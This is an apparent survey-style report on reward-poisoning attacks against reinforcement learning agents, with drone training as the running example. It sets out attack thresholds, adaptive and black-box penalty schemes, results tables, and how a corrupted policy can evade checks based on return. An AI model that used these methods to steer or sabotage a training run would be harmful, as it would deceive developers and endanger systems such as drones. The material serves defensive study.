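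Researchers usually describe the total amount of tampering by how it grows with the number of training episodes, $T$. If it grows in proportion to $T$, the attacker has to tamper as much at the end of training as at the beginning. If it grows like $\sqrt{T}$, it might be 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average change per episode falls from 0.01 to 0.001. A total that grows more slowly than $T$ is called sublinear, and it means the attacker can tamper less as training goes on.

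Tapering off is possible with the penalty design, which leaves the rewards for target actions alone. Suppose the false rewards make every departure from the target policy cost the learner at least $\varepsilon$ in expected return. The learner's regret, $R_T$, is the total return it has lost by not following the best policy from the start. The expected number of episodes with a departure is then at most

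$$N \le \frac{R_T}{\varepsilon}.$$

A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than $T$. If its regret is 200 after 10,000 episodes and 2,000 after a million, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, departures occur in at most 20% of the first 10,000 episodes and 2% of the first million. The attacker tampers with rewards only in these episodes, so the better the learner is at finding the best policy for the rewards it receives, the less tampering the attack needs.

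### A cap that is too small and a cap that is large enough

Zhang and colleagues asked what an attacker with a per-step cap $\Delta$ can do to a Q-learning agent. Because the cap limits the eventual shift in each Q-value to $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, the attacker can close a gap of at most twice that. Let $g(s)$ be the lead of the best action over the second best in state $s$, and let $g^\dagger(s)$ be its lead over the target action, both measured on the true Q-values. Three thresholds follow:

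$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\min_s g(s), \qquad \Delta_2 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\max_s g^\dagger(s), \qquad \Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\max_s g^\dagger(s).$$

If the cap is below $\Delta_1$, the agent ends up with the correct policy whatever the attacker does. Below $\Delta_2$, the attacker cannot make the agent keep the whole target policy, although the agent may not settle on the correct one either. Above $\Delta_3$, the attacker can always make the agent learn the target policy. The attacker builds a Q-table that raises the value of every target action by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and lowers the value of every competing action by the same amount, then uses the Bellman equation to find the rewards that would produce that table. None of these rewards differs from the true one by more than $\Delta$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $\Delta_3$ is 199 times $\Delta_2$, the same wide range as for recorded data,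 and the theory does not establish whether the attack can succeed when the cap is between the two.

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action has a much higher Q-value than any other. This would be hard to do for a drone. The theory assumes a finite list of actions, but a motor command can take any value in a range, and two nearly equal commands have nearly equal Q-values. The smallest gap is therefore practically zero, and so is $\Delta_1$. The second threshold could still be useful, because the attacker's target may be much worse than the best command.

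Zhang and colleagues calculated the thresholds for a chain of five states with a goal at the right-hand end. Every move costs 0.1, reaching the goal pays 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best policy is to go right everywhere. The attacker wants the agent to go left in the leftmost state, where it bumps into a wall, and right everywhere else. In the leftmost state, going right has a Q-value of 0.385 and going left has one of 0.247, a gap of 0.138. This gives $\Delta_2 = 0.0069$ and $\Delta_3 = 0.132$. In experiments, attacks also succeeded with a cap of 0.1, so a cap of $\Delta_3$ is sufficient but not necessary.

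### Why it helps to watch the learner

The attack behind $\Delta_3$ is fixed, meaning that the false reward depends only on the state and the action. On the chain, this attack can take a very long time because the agent soon learns to go right and then moves left only when it explores at random. It explored in 10% of its steps, and half of those moves went left, so it moved left with probability 0.05 and right with probability 0.95. Each extra state in the chain therefore multiplies the expected time to reach the left wall by about 0.95/0.05 = 19. Until the agent gets there, the attacker cannot teach it to go left in that state.

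An adaptive attacker also reads the agent's Q-table at every step. When the agent takes a wanted action, the attacker adds just enough reward to give that action the highest value after the next update. When the agent takes an unwanted action, the attacker subtracts enough reward to push its value below that of the wanted one. The attacker first uses these changes to lead the agent to the target state farthest from the start and teach it the target action there. It then moves on to the next farthest state, so that the finished states do not block the way to the remaining ones. On the chain, the attacker leads the agent to the wall, teaches it to bump, and then works back towards the right.

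Zhang and colleagues proved that in grid worlds this method needs a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, whereas fixed attacks can need exponentially many. The proof requires a large enough cap and few target states, since the bound grows exponentially with the number of target states. They also trained a second reinforcement learning agent to improve the attack. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 100,000, in which the chain agent did not yet have the target policy.

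| Attack on the chain | Per-step cap | Steps without the target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2 | 9,430 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 30.4 |
| Adaptive, improved by a learning attacker | 1 | 13 |

The adaptive attacks' larger cap does not explain most of the difference, because raising the cap improved fixed attacks only slightly. With a cap of 0.1, however, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. In chains of 3 to 12 states with a cap of 2, the time needed by the best fixed attack grew roughly exponentially with the chain's length, while the time for adaptive attacks grew in proportion to it. On a 10-by-10 grid with a harder target policy, the adaptive attack took about 1,000 steps, or about 500 with the learned improvement. A learning attacker that started from scratch did not achieve all the target actions in any of the four tests. These figures are numbers of steps, not changes in reward,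 so they do not show which attack has the smaller budget.

The agent's learning rate of 0.9 also made the adaptive attacks easier. To shift a Q-value by $x$ in one update, the attacker has to change the reward by $x/\alpha$, which is $1.1x$ for $\alpha = 0.9$ but $100x$ for $\alpha = 0.01$. Neural networks usually learn in small steps, so steering a drone's policy this way would probably take a much larger cap or many more repetitions. The attacker would also have to read the network's weights throughout training.

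### When false rewards must stay within a range

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that when a training program accepts only rewards between 0 and 1, an attacker who leaves the rewards for target actions unchanged cannot make the agent learn certain target policies. Their counterexample has two states, A and B, and lasts two steps. The attacker wants the agent to stay wherever it is.

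| State | Reward for staying | Reward for moving to the other state |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 |

An agent that starts in A and stays there earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it instead moves to B and stays there, the attacker can cut the reward for the move from 1 to 0, but staying in B is a target action, so its reward remains 0.6. This plan therefore earns at least 0.6, and the agent will prefer it.

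The attack fails by only 0.1. If the program accepted rewards slightly below −0.1, the attacker could make moving unattractive enough. The attacker could also succeed by cutting the reward for staying in B from 0.6 to 0.4. But if some episodes start in B, an agent that follows the target policy collects this false reward in each of them, and the total false reward grows in proportion to the length of training.

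An attacker who can also replace the agent's actions can get around the limit. Whenever the agent chooses an unwanted action, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave A therefore stays there and receives 0, and if it then chooses to stay, it earns at most 0.25 in the whole episode. Rangi and colleagues proved that this attack works for any target policy without knowledge of the task. The amount of tampering, counting both reward changes and replaced actions, grows like $\sqrt{T}$ apart from logarithmic factors, and no attack can guarantee a slower growth rate against every efficient learner. Rangi and colleagues mention drone patrols against poachers as a system in which an adversary might falsify both rewards and actions, but their results are theoretical and were not tested on drones.

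If rewards have no limits, an attacker can succeed by changing only the rewards, and the amount of tampering needed again grows like $\sqrt{T}$, even if the attacker does not know the task. The attacker estimates the average rewards during training and gives each unwanted action a penalty that outweighs anything the agent could earn afterwards. If average rewards lie between −1 and 1 and 100 steps remain, the penalty can be about 200. Clipping all rewards to their normal range after the point of tampering would stop this attack, but it does not make every task safe, because the counterexample proves only that an attacker cannot make the agent learn some policies in some tasks.

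### Protection from shared features

Researchers first learned how to identify protected tasks among bandits, in which the agent's choice earns a reward but does not affect what happens next. According to *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021), an attacker with a sublinear budget can always succeed in an ordinary bandit, where each action has its own reward. In a linear bandit, the expected reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, so evidence about one action also changes the learner's estimates for others.

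Suppose a learner can choose 0%, 50% or 100% thrust and assumes that the reward is a straight-line function of thrust. Its estimate for 50% is always the average of its estimates for the other two, so false rewards can never make 50% look better than both. If the learner also uses the square of the thrust as a feature, false rewards can make 50% look best, even though the physical task is the same.

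Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended this idea to tasks with several steps. They studied linear Markov decision processes, in which an episode has $H$ steps and both the rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear in a list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$:

$$r_h(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top \theta_h, \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(s,a)\, P_h^{(i)}(s').$$

Here $h$ is the step, $\theta_h$ is a list of reward weights, and each $P_h^{(i)}$ is a probability distribution over next states. The features can be complicated functions, such as the output of a neural network. An ordinary table is the special case with one feature for each state-action pair. Because the rewards and transitions are both linear in the features, the Q-values are too.

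To find out whether an attacker can install a target policy $\pi^\dagger$, they solve a convex optimisation problem, a type that standard software can solve reliably. It looks for false reward weights $\theta_h^\dagger$ that give the target policy the largest possible lead $\epsilon$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^* = \max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\;\; & \epsilon \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge \epsilon + Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a) \quad \text{for every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s), \\
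& \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta_h^\dagger = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))^\top \theta_h, \\
& \lVert \theta_h^\dagger \rVert \le \sqrt{d}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint requires a margin, as in the attack on recorded data, but only in states that the target policy reaches, because a learner that follows the policy never visits the others. The second constraint keeps the rewards for target actions in those states at their true values, as in the penalty design. The third limits the size of the reward weights, which limits how extreme the false rewards can be.

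If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, a no-regret learner loses at least $\epsilon^*$ in reward each time it departs from the target policy. Departures therefore become rare, the attacker's total tampering grows sublinearly, and the task is attackable. If $\epsilon^*$ is zero, the attacker can at best make the target action tie with a rival. The learner can then choose the rival forever without losing reward, so the attacker cannot force it to choose the target.

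If $\epsilon^*$ is negative, some rival action stays ahead unless the attacker also changes the rewards for target actions. The proof assumes that an attack has succeeded with a sublinear amount of tampering and derives a contradiction. The learner would have followed the target policy in almost every episode, and so little tampering, spread over so many episodes, would hardly affect its estimates along that path. Those estimates would then give a solution to the optimisation problem with a lead of at least zero, which is impossible when $\epsilon^*$ is negative. In Rangi and colleagues' counterexample, $\epsilon^* = -0.1$, so the attack fails by a margin of 0.1.

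Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call tasks with a zero or negative $\epsilon^*$ intrinsically robust, because the learner needs no special defence. For negative values, the term is broader than the proof, which establishes resistance only for a version of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear tasks, set to keep its weights closer to zero than usual. Another learner, or the same learner with different features, might still be vulnerable.

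### Attacking without knowing the task

The optimisation problem assumes a white-box attacker. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed a black-box attack, in which the attacker knows the features but not the rewards or the probabilities of the next states. For the first $T_1$ episodes, the attacker steers the learner towards the target policy, if necessary by falsifying the rewards for target actions as well, and records the true rewards. The attacker then uses the records to estimate how large a penalty each rival action needs, and from that point on mainly penalises departures. A longer first stage gives better estimates but requires more tampering. With $T_1$ proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, and $S$ standing for the number of states, the total cost is at most of order

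$$d^{3/2} H^{5/2} S\, T^{3/4},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This is sublinear, but it grows faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Between 10,000 and a million episodes, $T^{3/4}$ rises from 1,000 to about 31,600.

The bound depends on many assumptions. The learner must build a model of the task and act on the most favourable version that fits its data. It must explore enough for the attacker's estimates to be reliable, and episodes must stay within a known set of states. The false rewards must stay within the permitted range, and both stages must give the target policy a large enough lead. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also assume, rather than prove, a limit on the learner's regret after the first stage. If the procedure fails, it labels the task "non-attackable", but they note that a different attack might still succeed.

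The bound describes how fast the total change to the rewards grows, but it is of little use for predicting the actual amount. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total change cannot exceed $HT$. For a small task with 20 states, 10 features and 10 steps, the bound falls below $HT$ only after about $10^{17}$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Tests on simulated control tasks

Real control tasks are rarely linear in any features that a designer could write down, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues learned the features with a method called CTRL. *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) introduced CTRL, which trains neural networks to tell real transitions from false ones to obtain an approximately linear description of the task.

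The experiments used three continuous control tasks, which the paper calls MuJoCo benchmarks (MuJoCo is a widely used physics simulator), and a small grid game called FrozenLake. In Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional legged robot is meant to run forwards, and the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In MountainCar, a car is meant to climb one hill, and the attacker wanted it to climb the opposite one. In Pendulum, the agent is meant to balance a pendulum upright, and the attacker wanted it held at 90 degrees.

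CTRL gives a different result each time it runs, so the team repeated it, stopping some runs early, until they had 100 representations of each task that the optimisation problem classified as attackable and 100 that it classified as robust. To test these predictions, they attacked a learner on each representation for up to 20,000 episodes. The tampering check fitted a straight line to the attacker's total tampering over the first 500 time steps and tested whether the later total stayed below that line. The behaviour check tested whether the learner ended up doing roughly what the attacker wanted. The table shows how often each check matched the prediction, as a percentage of cases.

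| Task | Predicted attackable: cost | Predicted attackable: behaviour | Predicted robust: cost | Predicted robust: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The predictions were usually right, but wrongly classifying a case as robust was both the more common mistake and the more dangerous one. In 7% to 12% of the cases classified as robust, the learner still adopted the attacker's behaviour. Both checks are also rough. A total would count as sublinear even if it kept growing steadily, only slightly more slowly than at first. In FrozenLake, the attack counted as a success whenever the agent failed to reach its goal, for any reason.

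In a separate test on artificial linear tasks, the team added random errors to the reward weights. When $\epsilon^*$ was more than 0.1 away from zero, the classification remained correct at least 98% of the time. When $\epsilon^*$ was closer to zero, accuracy fell from 98% without errors to 60% with the largest errors. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed the classification, but even small errors in the features often did.

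Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the result concerns the learned linear representation and that there may be no guarantee for the original environment. In their conclusion, they are more confident and call intrinsic robustness a strong safeguard for applied systems. The experiments better support the caution, because the same Half-Cheetah simulator produced both attackable and robust representations. The results also do not show how common robust representations are, because the team kept running CTRL until it had 100 of each.

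### What a drone team could learn from the test

A drone team could probably run such a test, because researchers have already used features of this kind to control real drones. In *Skill Transfer and Discovery for Sim-to-Real Learning*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2024) learned linear features in a simulator and used them to make small Crazyflie quadcopters hover, take off, land and follow set paths. The simulated features did not fully describe real flight, so the researchers learned additional ones from flight data, which improved real-world tracking by up to 30.2%. Additional features usually give an attacker more freedom, as the squared thrust did, so a task that is robust with the simulator's features might become attackable once a team adds those that the real drone needs.

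A positive $\epsilon^*$ would be the more useful result. The solution includes the false reward weights, so the team could train a policy on them in the simulator and see whether the drone learns the unwanted behaviour. If it did, the team would have a concrete reason to protect the reward data.

A zero or negative result would mean that, with these features and this target policy, at least one learner can withstand small amounts of reward tampering. The team would have to repeat the test for every other behaviour it feared, and the result would not cover attackers who also change actions or the simulator's physics. It also might not apply to the neural networks used in drone racing, which are not restricted to a fixed list of features.

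The result would also offer little protection against someone who can edit the reward code. Robustness here means that the attacker has to keep changing rewards throughout training, which is a serious obstacle only for an attacker who must intercept each reward separately.

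## How is a deep reinforcement learning agent steered during training?

The proven thresholds and budgets for attacks on learners apply to agents that keep a table of Q-values or rely on a fixed list of features. Racing drones use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table and learns its own features during training. For these agents, researchers mostly run an attack and measure the effect. The four main studies below used simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a one-legged robot hop, and none used a drone.

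### Why a network is harder to predict than a table

A false reward changes one entry in a table of Q-values. A network computes all its Q-values from the same weights, so an update for one state also changes the values of others. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, the next update shifts the Q-value of another state and action, $\tilde s$ and $\tilde a$, by roughly an extra

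$$\alpha\,\delta\;\nabla Q(s,a)^\top\,\nabla Q(\tilde s,\tilde a),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and each gradient $\nabla Q$ lists how strongly that Q-value depends on each weight. In a table, the product of the gradients is 1 for the altered entry and 0 for every other. In a network it can be large or small, positive or negative, and it changes as the weights change. To calculate the effect of a false reward in advance, the attacker would need the weights at every step.

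How far an update spreads from one state to others depends on the algorithm. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that networks trained to estimate values behave much like lookup tables, in that an update for one state has little effect on others. In networks trained by policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly, an update for one state had a large effect on the policy in others. Swift was trained with proximal policy optimisation, a policy gradient method, so a false reward at one gate might change how a drone flies through the rest of the track.

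When a network learns Q-values, the target for each update comes from the same weights that the update changes, so the network is "chasing its own tail", as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it. Estimates can grow without limit when an agent approximates its values, builds targets from its own estimates and learns from data that a different policy collected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this can happen even in a tiny problem with no deep network. Many algorithms work well despite combining all three conditions, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), but the proofs about tables do not cover them.

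Computing the best attack also becomes impractical, because the difficulty grows with the number of states and actions, and a continuous control task has infinitely many. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore predicted only what a competent learner would end up doing, rather than its individual updates.

### How exploration helps the attacker

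An agent has to try an action to find out how much reward it brings. With most algorithms, the agent usually chooses the action that looks best so far, but occasionally chooses at random or adds noise to its choice. If false rewards make a good action look bad early in training, the agent soon chooses it only rarely and so collects little of the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Suppose an agent has four actions and an attacker penalises all of them except the target action. The agent begins by choosing at random, so the attacker alters 75% of the rewards. The penalties lower the agent's estimates for the other three actions until the target action looks best. The agent then chooses the target action by default and a random action 10% of the time, so it departs from the target in only 7.5% of steps. The attacker, still following the same rule, now alters a tenth as many rewards as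 at the start. The agent's new behaviour also takes it to different states, so it collects more experience of the situations that the target policy leads to.

Experiments support this account, including its last stage. On MountainCar, Xu and colleagues found that agents rarely took the penalised actions after the first few rounds of training. In the versions of Half-Cheetah that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues classified as attackable, the weights of the victim's network also approached those of a network trained to run backwards. In the robust versions, the weights did not converge in this way, and the tampering never tapered off.

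False rewards that do not favour any particular behaviour may only slow the agent's learning. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), a review of security problems in deep reinforcement learning, describes an attack that reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards in each training batch, targeting those with the most influence on the network's error. The attack impaired training, but the agent still learned the optimal actions given enough time. Because the targeted rewards were selected anew in each batch, the attack probably never consistently favoured other actions.

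### Making the agent fail

Xu, Zeng and Singh's attacker wants the agent to perform badly and does not care how. The attacker knows the possible states and actions, and sees the current state, action and reward at each step. It does not know the learning algorithm, the reward function or how the environment responds to actions, and lacks the memory and computing power to learn them during the attack.

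The attacker imagines an environment identical to the real one except for its reward function, $\hat R$, and replaces each true reward with the one from $\hat R$. The agent is then in effect training in the imagined environment. If its learning algorithm works well, it will find a nearly optimal policy for $\hat R$, whatever the details of its network. The attacker therefore needs an $\hat R$ whose best policies do badly on the true rewards. The attacker also saves effort if $\hat R$ equals the true reward for the actions those policies take, as in the penalty design.

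Xu and colleagues built two attacks on this principle, both starting from a randomly generated policy. Action evasion penalises the agent for acting like the random policy, so it learns to avoid some arbitrary action in every state. In a maze with a single correct turning, this can keep it from ever reaching the exit. The second attack, action inducing, penalises the agent for acting unlike the random policy, so it learns to wander. This should work better in an open space, where an agent trained to avoid certain actions would take another route.

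The number of altered steps depends on how quickly the agent settles down. Suppose the learner, with probability at least $1-p$, takes the imagined environment's best actions in all but a share $\eta$ of its training steps. When the actions form a finite list, the expected share of altered steps is then at most

$$(1-p)\,\eta + p.$$

With $\eta = 0.02$ and $p = 0.01$, this is about 3%.

Xu and colleagues attacked two forms of deep Q-learning (dueling and double dueling) on four tasks with a few discrete actions (CartPole, LunarLander, MountainCar and Acrobot). They also attacked DDPG, TD3, SAC and proximal policy optimisation on four simulated robots with continuous actions (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer). In most experiments, the attacker could alter between 0.5% and 20% of the training steps. The most detailed results are for Hopper, a one-legged robot trained for 600,000 steps.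 The table shows the return of the best policy the agent found during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Share of steps altered | TD3, evasion | TD3, inducing | SAC, evasion | SAC, inducing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,502 | 3,502 | 3,496 | 3,496 |
| 0.1% | 3,443 | 3,452 | 3,463 | 3,397 |
| 0.5% | 2,845 | 3,072 | 3,335 | 3,489 |
| 1% | 159 | 963 | 2,220 | 2,224 |
| 2% | 23 | 1,501 | 55 | 2,901 |

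Action evasion on 1% of steps reduced the TD3 agent's return by 95%. Altering 1% of the rewards without a plan did far less damage. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount at random moments left the agent with a return of 3,482, and reversing the sign of the reward left it with 3,157.

The tampering was larger than the 1% figure suggests, because each altered reward changed by 25. In Hopper, the average reward per step ranges from 0 for the worst policies to about 4 for the best. A change of 25 is more than six times that range and would be obvious to anyone who looked at individual rewards. Across the 6,000 altered steps, the changes total 150,000, or about 6% of the reward the best policy could have collected during training.

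Both attacks failed in a few cases, such as LunarLander with dueling Q-learning, and more tampering with the inducing attack sometimes hurt the agent less. An attacker who does not know the task cannot tell in advance which attack will work better. Evasion was much stronger on HalfCheetah with DDPG, while inducing was stronger on MountainCar with dueling Q-learning.

A separate test used proximal policy optimisation on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. Evasion reduced the average return over all of training from 30.07 to 14.75. When the attacker had an expert policy and penalised the agent for imitating it, the average fell to −2.16. However, the attacker could change the rewards in each batch by a root-mean-square amount of up to 1, which is large for a task where policies differ by at most about 0.12 in average reward per step.

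### Steering towards a chosen behaviour

In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) studied an attacker who knows equally little but has the more ambitious aim of making the agent follow a particular target policy. They published a revised version in a journal as *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2025). The target policy specifies the agent's behaviour in every state, unlike a backdoor, which changes behaviour only when a trigger is present.

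They measured success by how far the agent's actions during training were from the target actions. In a task with discrete actions, the distance $d$ is 0 if the two actions are the same and 1 if they differ. For continuous actions, it is the ordinary distance between them divided by the largest distance possible. Averaged over all $T$ training steps, this gives

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(a_t,\pi^\dagger(s_t)\big).$$

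The attack, which Xu and Singh call the adaptive target attack, subtracts a penalty in proportion to the distance:

$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) - \Delta\, d\big(a,\pi^\dagger(s)\big).$$

Despite its name, the rule stays the same throughout training. The attacker only has to store the target policy and compare it with what the agent does. For continuous actions, the sloping penalty also guides the agent towards the target action, since every small step closer raises the reward. A flat penalty for all actions outside a fixed radius worked less well, probably because it doesn't guide the agent in this way.

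The theory again assumes an efficient learner, meaning that in a large class of environments, with probability at least $1-p$, the average distance between the learner's actions and the best ones is at most a small number $\eta$. If the altered environment belongs to this class and the target policy is the best one in it, then $\bar d$ is at most $\eta + p$, and the total change to the rewards is at most $(\eta+p)\,T\Delta$. Xu and Singh assume that the altered environment belongs to this class and support the assumption with experiments. Whether the target policy is the best one depends on $\Delta$, and when they made $\Delta$ very small, the agent sometimes behaved almost as if there were no attack.

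The experiments used three kinds of target policy: randomly generated, mediocre and expert at the original task. The table gives some of the 2023 results. Its last column shows the 2022 general-failure study's estimate of the difference in average true reward per step between the best and worst policies.

| Task, target and algorithm | Distance without attack | Distance with attack | Average change per step | Range of true reward per step |
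|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, random, double dueling | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Acrobot, expert, double dueling | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| CartPole, expert, dueling | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Hopper, random, DDPG | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Hopper, expert, DDPG | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Walker2d, expert, SAC | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 | 5 |

On Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, the agent departed from the random target in only 2% of steps, after fairly little tampering. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the attacker changed the rewards by almost twice their useful range, averaged over every step of training, and the agent still ended up only moderately close to the target. Xu and Singh describe their budgets as limited, but that is hard to accept for the last two rows. The measure also does not capture consequences, since a drone's commands could be close to the target's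 on average and still differ at a critical moment.

### An attacker who learns during the attack

In Xu and Singh's attack, the attacker chooses the penalty in advance without knowing whether it is large enough. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, designed an attack in which the attacker works out the false rewards while the agent trains, again to make it learn a policy of the attacker's choice. The attacker does not know the learning algorithm or the probabilities of the next states, but does know which next states are possible after each action.

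This attacker intercepts the data on the way to the agent and can change the reported next state as well as the reward. With probability $q$, it replaces the next state with one drawn at random from the $n$ possible ones, so the agent learns from the altered probabilities

$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a) = (1-q)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \frac{q}{n}.$$

The false state is always one that could really have occurred. The attacker also keeps a table of the Q-values it wants the agent to learn. After each batch of data, it adjusts the false rewards to fit that table, and adjusts the table to give the target actions a lead while keeping the false rewards close to the true ones. A growing penalty makes the lead more important as training goes on. The attacker has no fixed budget, but it tries to minimise the squared changes to the rewards plus a weighted sum of the squared values of $q$.

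Li and colleagues tested the attack on a Q-learning agent in a small maze. The agent received a reward of −1 for each move, −5 for entering a grey cell and 10 for reaching the destination. It would normally have turned right at the start, but after the attack it went down and through the grey cells. The target action's Q-value exceeded the next highest by 1, as intended. The result held over five runs.

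The maze was much easier to attack than a flight task would be. It had few enough states to fit in a table, and at each iteration the simulator supplied an example of every action in every state. The attacker therefore never had to wait for the agent to explore or steer it toward particular states. The experiment shows that an attacker can learn suitable false rewards during training, but it does not show that this would work on a deep network whose training data depends on its own actions.

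### Poisoning a fixed data set

An agent that learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings, does not explore, so an attacker cannot exploit its exploration. If the recordings include an expert, the agent has access to the expert's actions even when the rewards are corrupted. Most offline algorithms are also pessimistic: they avoid behaviour that the data do not cover, because its results are unknown. An attacker can therefore steer them only towards behaviour that is already in the recordings.

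*Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) introduces the Policy Contrast Attack, which aims to make the victim's trained policy perform poorly in general. The attacker has the whole data set but does not know which algorithm the victim will use. The attacker first reverses the sign of every reward and trains on the altered data to get roughly the worst policy the data support, then trains a set of good policies on rewards closer to the true ones. Finally, the attacker raises the rewards for recorded actions that resemble the bad policy's and sets the rewards for those that resemble the good policies' to a low value.

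The attacker could change each reward by up to twice the largest reward in the data, and could change the rewards in total by as much as reversing a random 30% of them would. The data came from D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. Scores were scaled so that an expert gets about 100.

| Recordings and victim's algorithm | No attack | 30% reversed at random | Policy Contrast Attack |
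|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 |
| HalfCheetah, replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 |
| Walker2d, medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 |
| Walker2d, replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 |
| Hopper, replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 |

The total score fell by 32%, compared with 15% for random reversal. Losses in single cases ranged from 11% to 64%, and the two largest came from replay data, which a policy had collected while it was still learning. Such data contain many kinds of bad behaviour, which may give the attacker more to exploit. However, random reversal did more damage than this attack on the Hopper replay data, and an attack adapted from the 2022 work did more on the HalfCheetah replay data, cutting the score to 1.7.

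The victim often kept most of its performance even when the attacker had access to all the data and a large budget. In live training on Hopper, by contrast, altering 1% of the steps could ruin the agent. The two experiments used different algorithms and budgets, so they do not isolate the effect of exploration, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if exploration makes an agent more vulnerable.

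### Slow changes and abrupt ones

Neither Xu and Singh's study nor Li and colleagues' shows that an attacker should increase the false rewards slowly. In Xu and Singh's training records, the agent's actions moved gradually towards the target, but the penalty rule was at full strength from the first step. The gradual change came from the way the agent learns, not from the attacker's timing. Li and colleagues used an attacker that changed its false rewards step by step because it was still working them out, but they did not compare it with one that started with the final values.

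The closest available comparison is a test on MountainCar in which Xu and Singh limited the total change to the rewards. The attacker could change each reward by up to 3, but the changes could average no more than 0.3 per training step. They compared their adaptive target attack with a greedy attack that adds 3 whenever the agent takes the target action and subtracts 3 otherwise. The greedy attack alters every reward, so it reached the limit in the first tenth of training, after 24,000 of 240,000 steps. The agent then received true rewards and soon drifted away from the target. Under the adaptive target attack, the agent stayed close to the target for much longer and drifted away only slowly, because it seldom tried the actions whose true rewards would have corrected it.

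This shows that an attack is more effective when it spreads its budget over training and leaves the target action's reward unchanged. It doesn't show that small early changes are better than large ones, because the two attacks differed in both which rewards they altered and how long they lasted. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacks are not evidence that gradual changes work better either, because they sometimes made large changes at once.

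Starting with small penalties could even be wasteful. In the example with four actions, an agent that still prefers one of the wrong actions takes the target action in only 2.5% of steps. Until the penalties are large enough to change its preference, the attacker has to alter the other 97.5% of rewards and gains little from it. Once the preference changes, the attacker has to alter only 7.5%. Both attacks based on an imagined environment also assume that the agent's training environment stays the same, which is not true if the rewards keep shifting.

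The main argument for corrupting rewards slowly is that a developer who compares this week's rewards with last week's might notice a sudden change but miss a small daily one. This inference is reasonable, but none of the four studies tested it. To test it, researchers would have to give two attackers the same rule and total budget, let one begin at full strength and the other build up, and then compare the resulting policies and how soon a monitor raises an alarm.

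## How can a corrupted policy still look normal?

A team that trains a drone usually judges the policy by its return, first on a chart during training and then in test flights. A corrupted policy can pass these checks if the chart uses the corrupted reward, if the policy has changed in a way that nobody measures, or if the bad behaviour appears only in rare situations or when the attacker triggers it.

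The chart is misleading whenever the training program plots numbers that the attacker has altered. In the earlier two-route example, a bonus on the detour raised the reported return to 10.5 while the true return fell to 9. Developers can correct this error by scoring the finished policy with a clean copy of the reward function, on a machine that the attacker cannot reach.

A policy's true return may not reveal an attack, because a corrupted policy can score as well as a normal one. Suppose a delivery drone can pass a building on either side in the same time. An attacker who adds a small bonus for passing on the left gets a drone that always flies over a particular courtyard, without changing its true return. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) point out in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that many tasks allow several optimal policies that visit different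 states or take different actions. To notice the change, the developers would have to record the drone's route as well as its return.

Bad behaviour in rare situations does lower the true return, but the loss can disappear in the average.

### What an average hides

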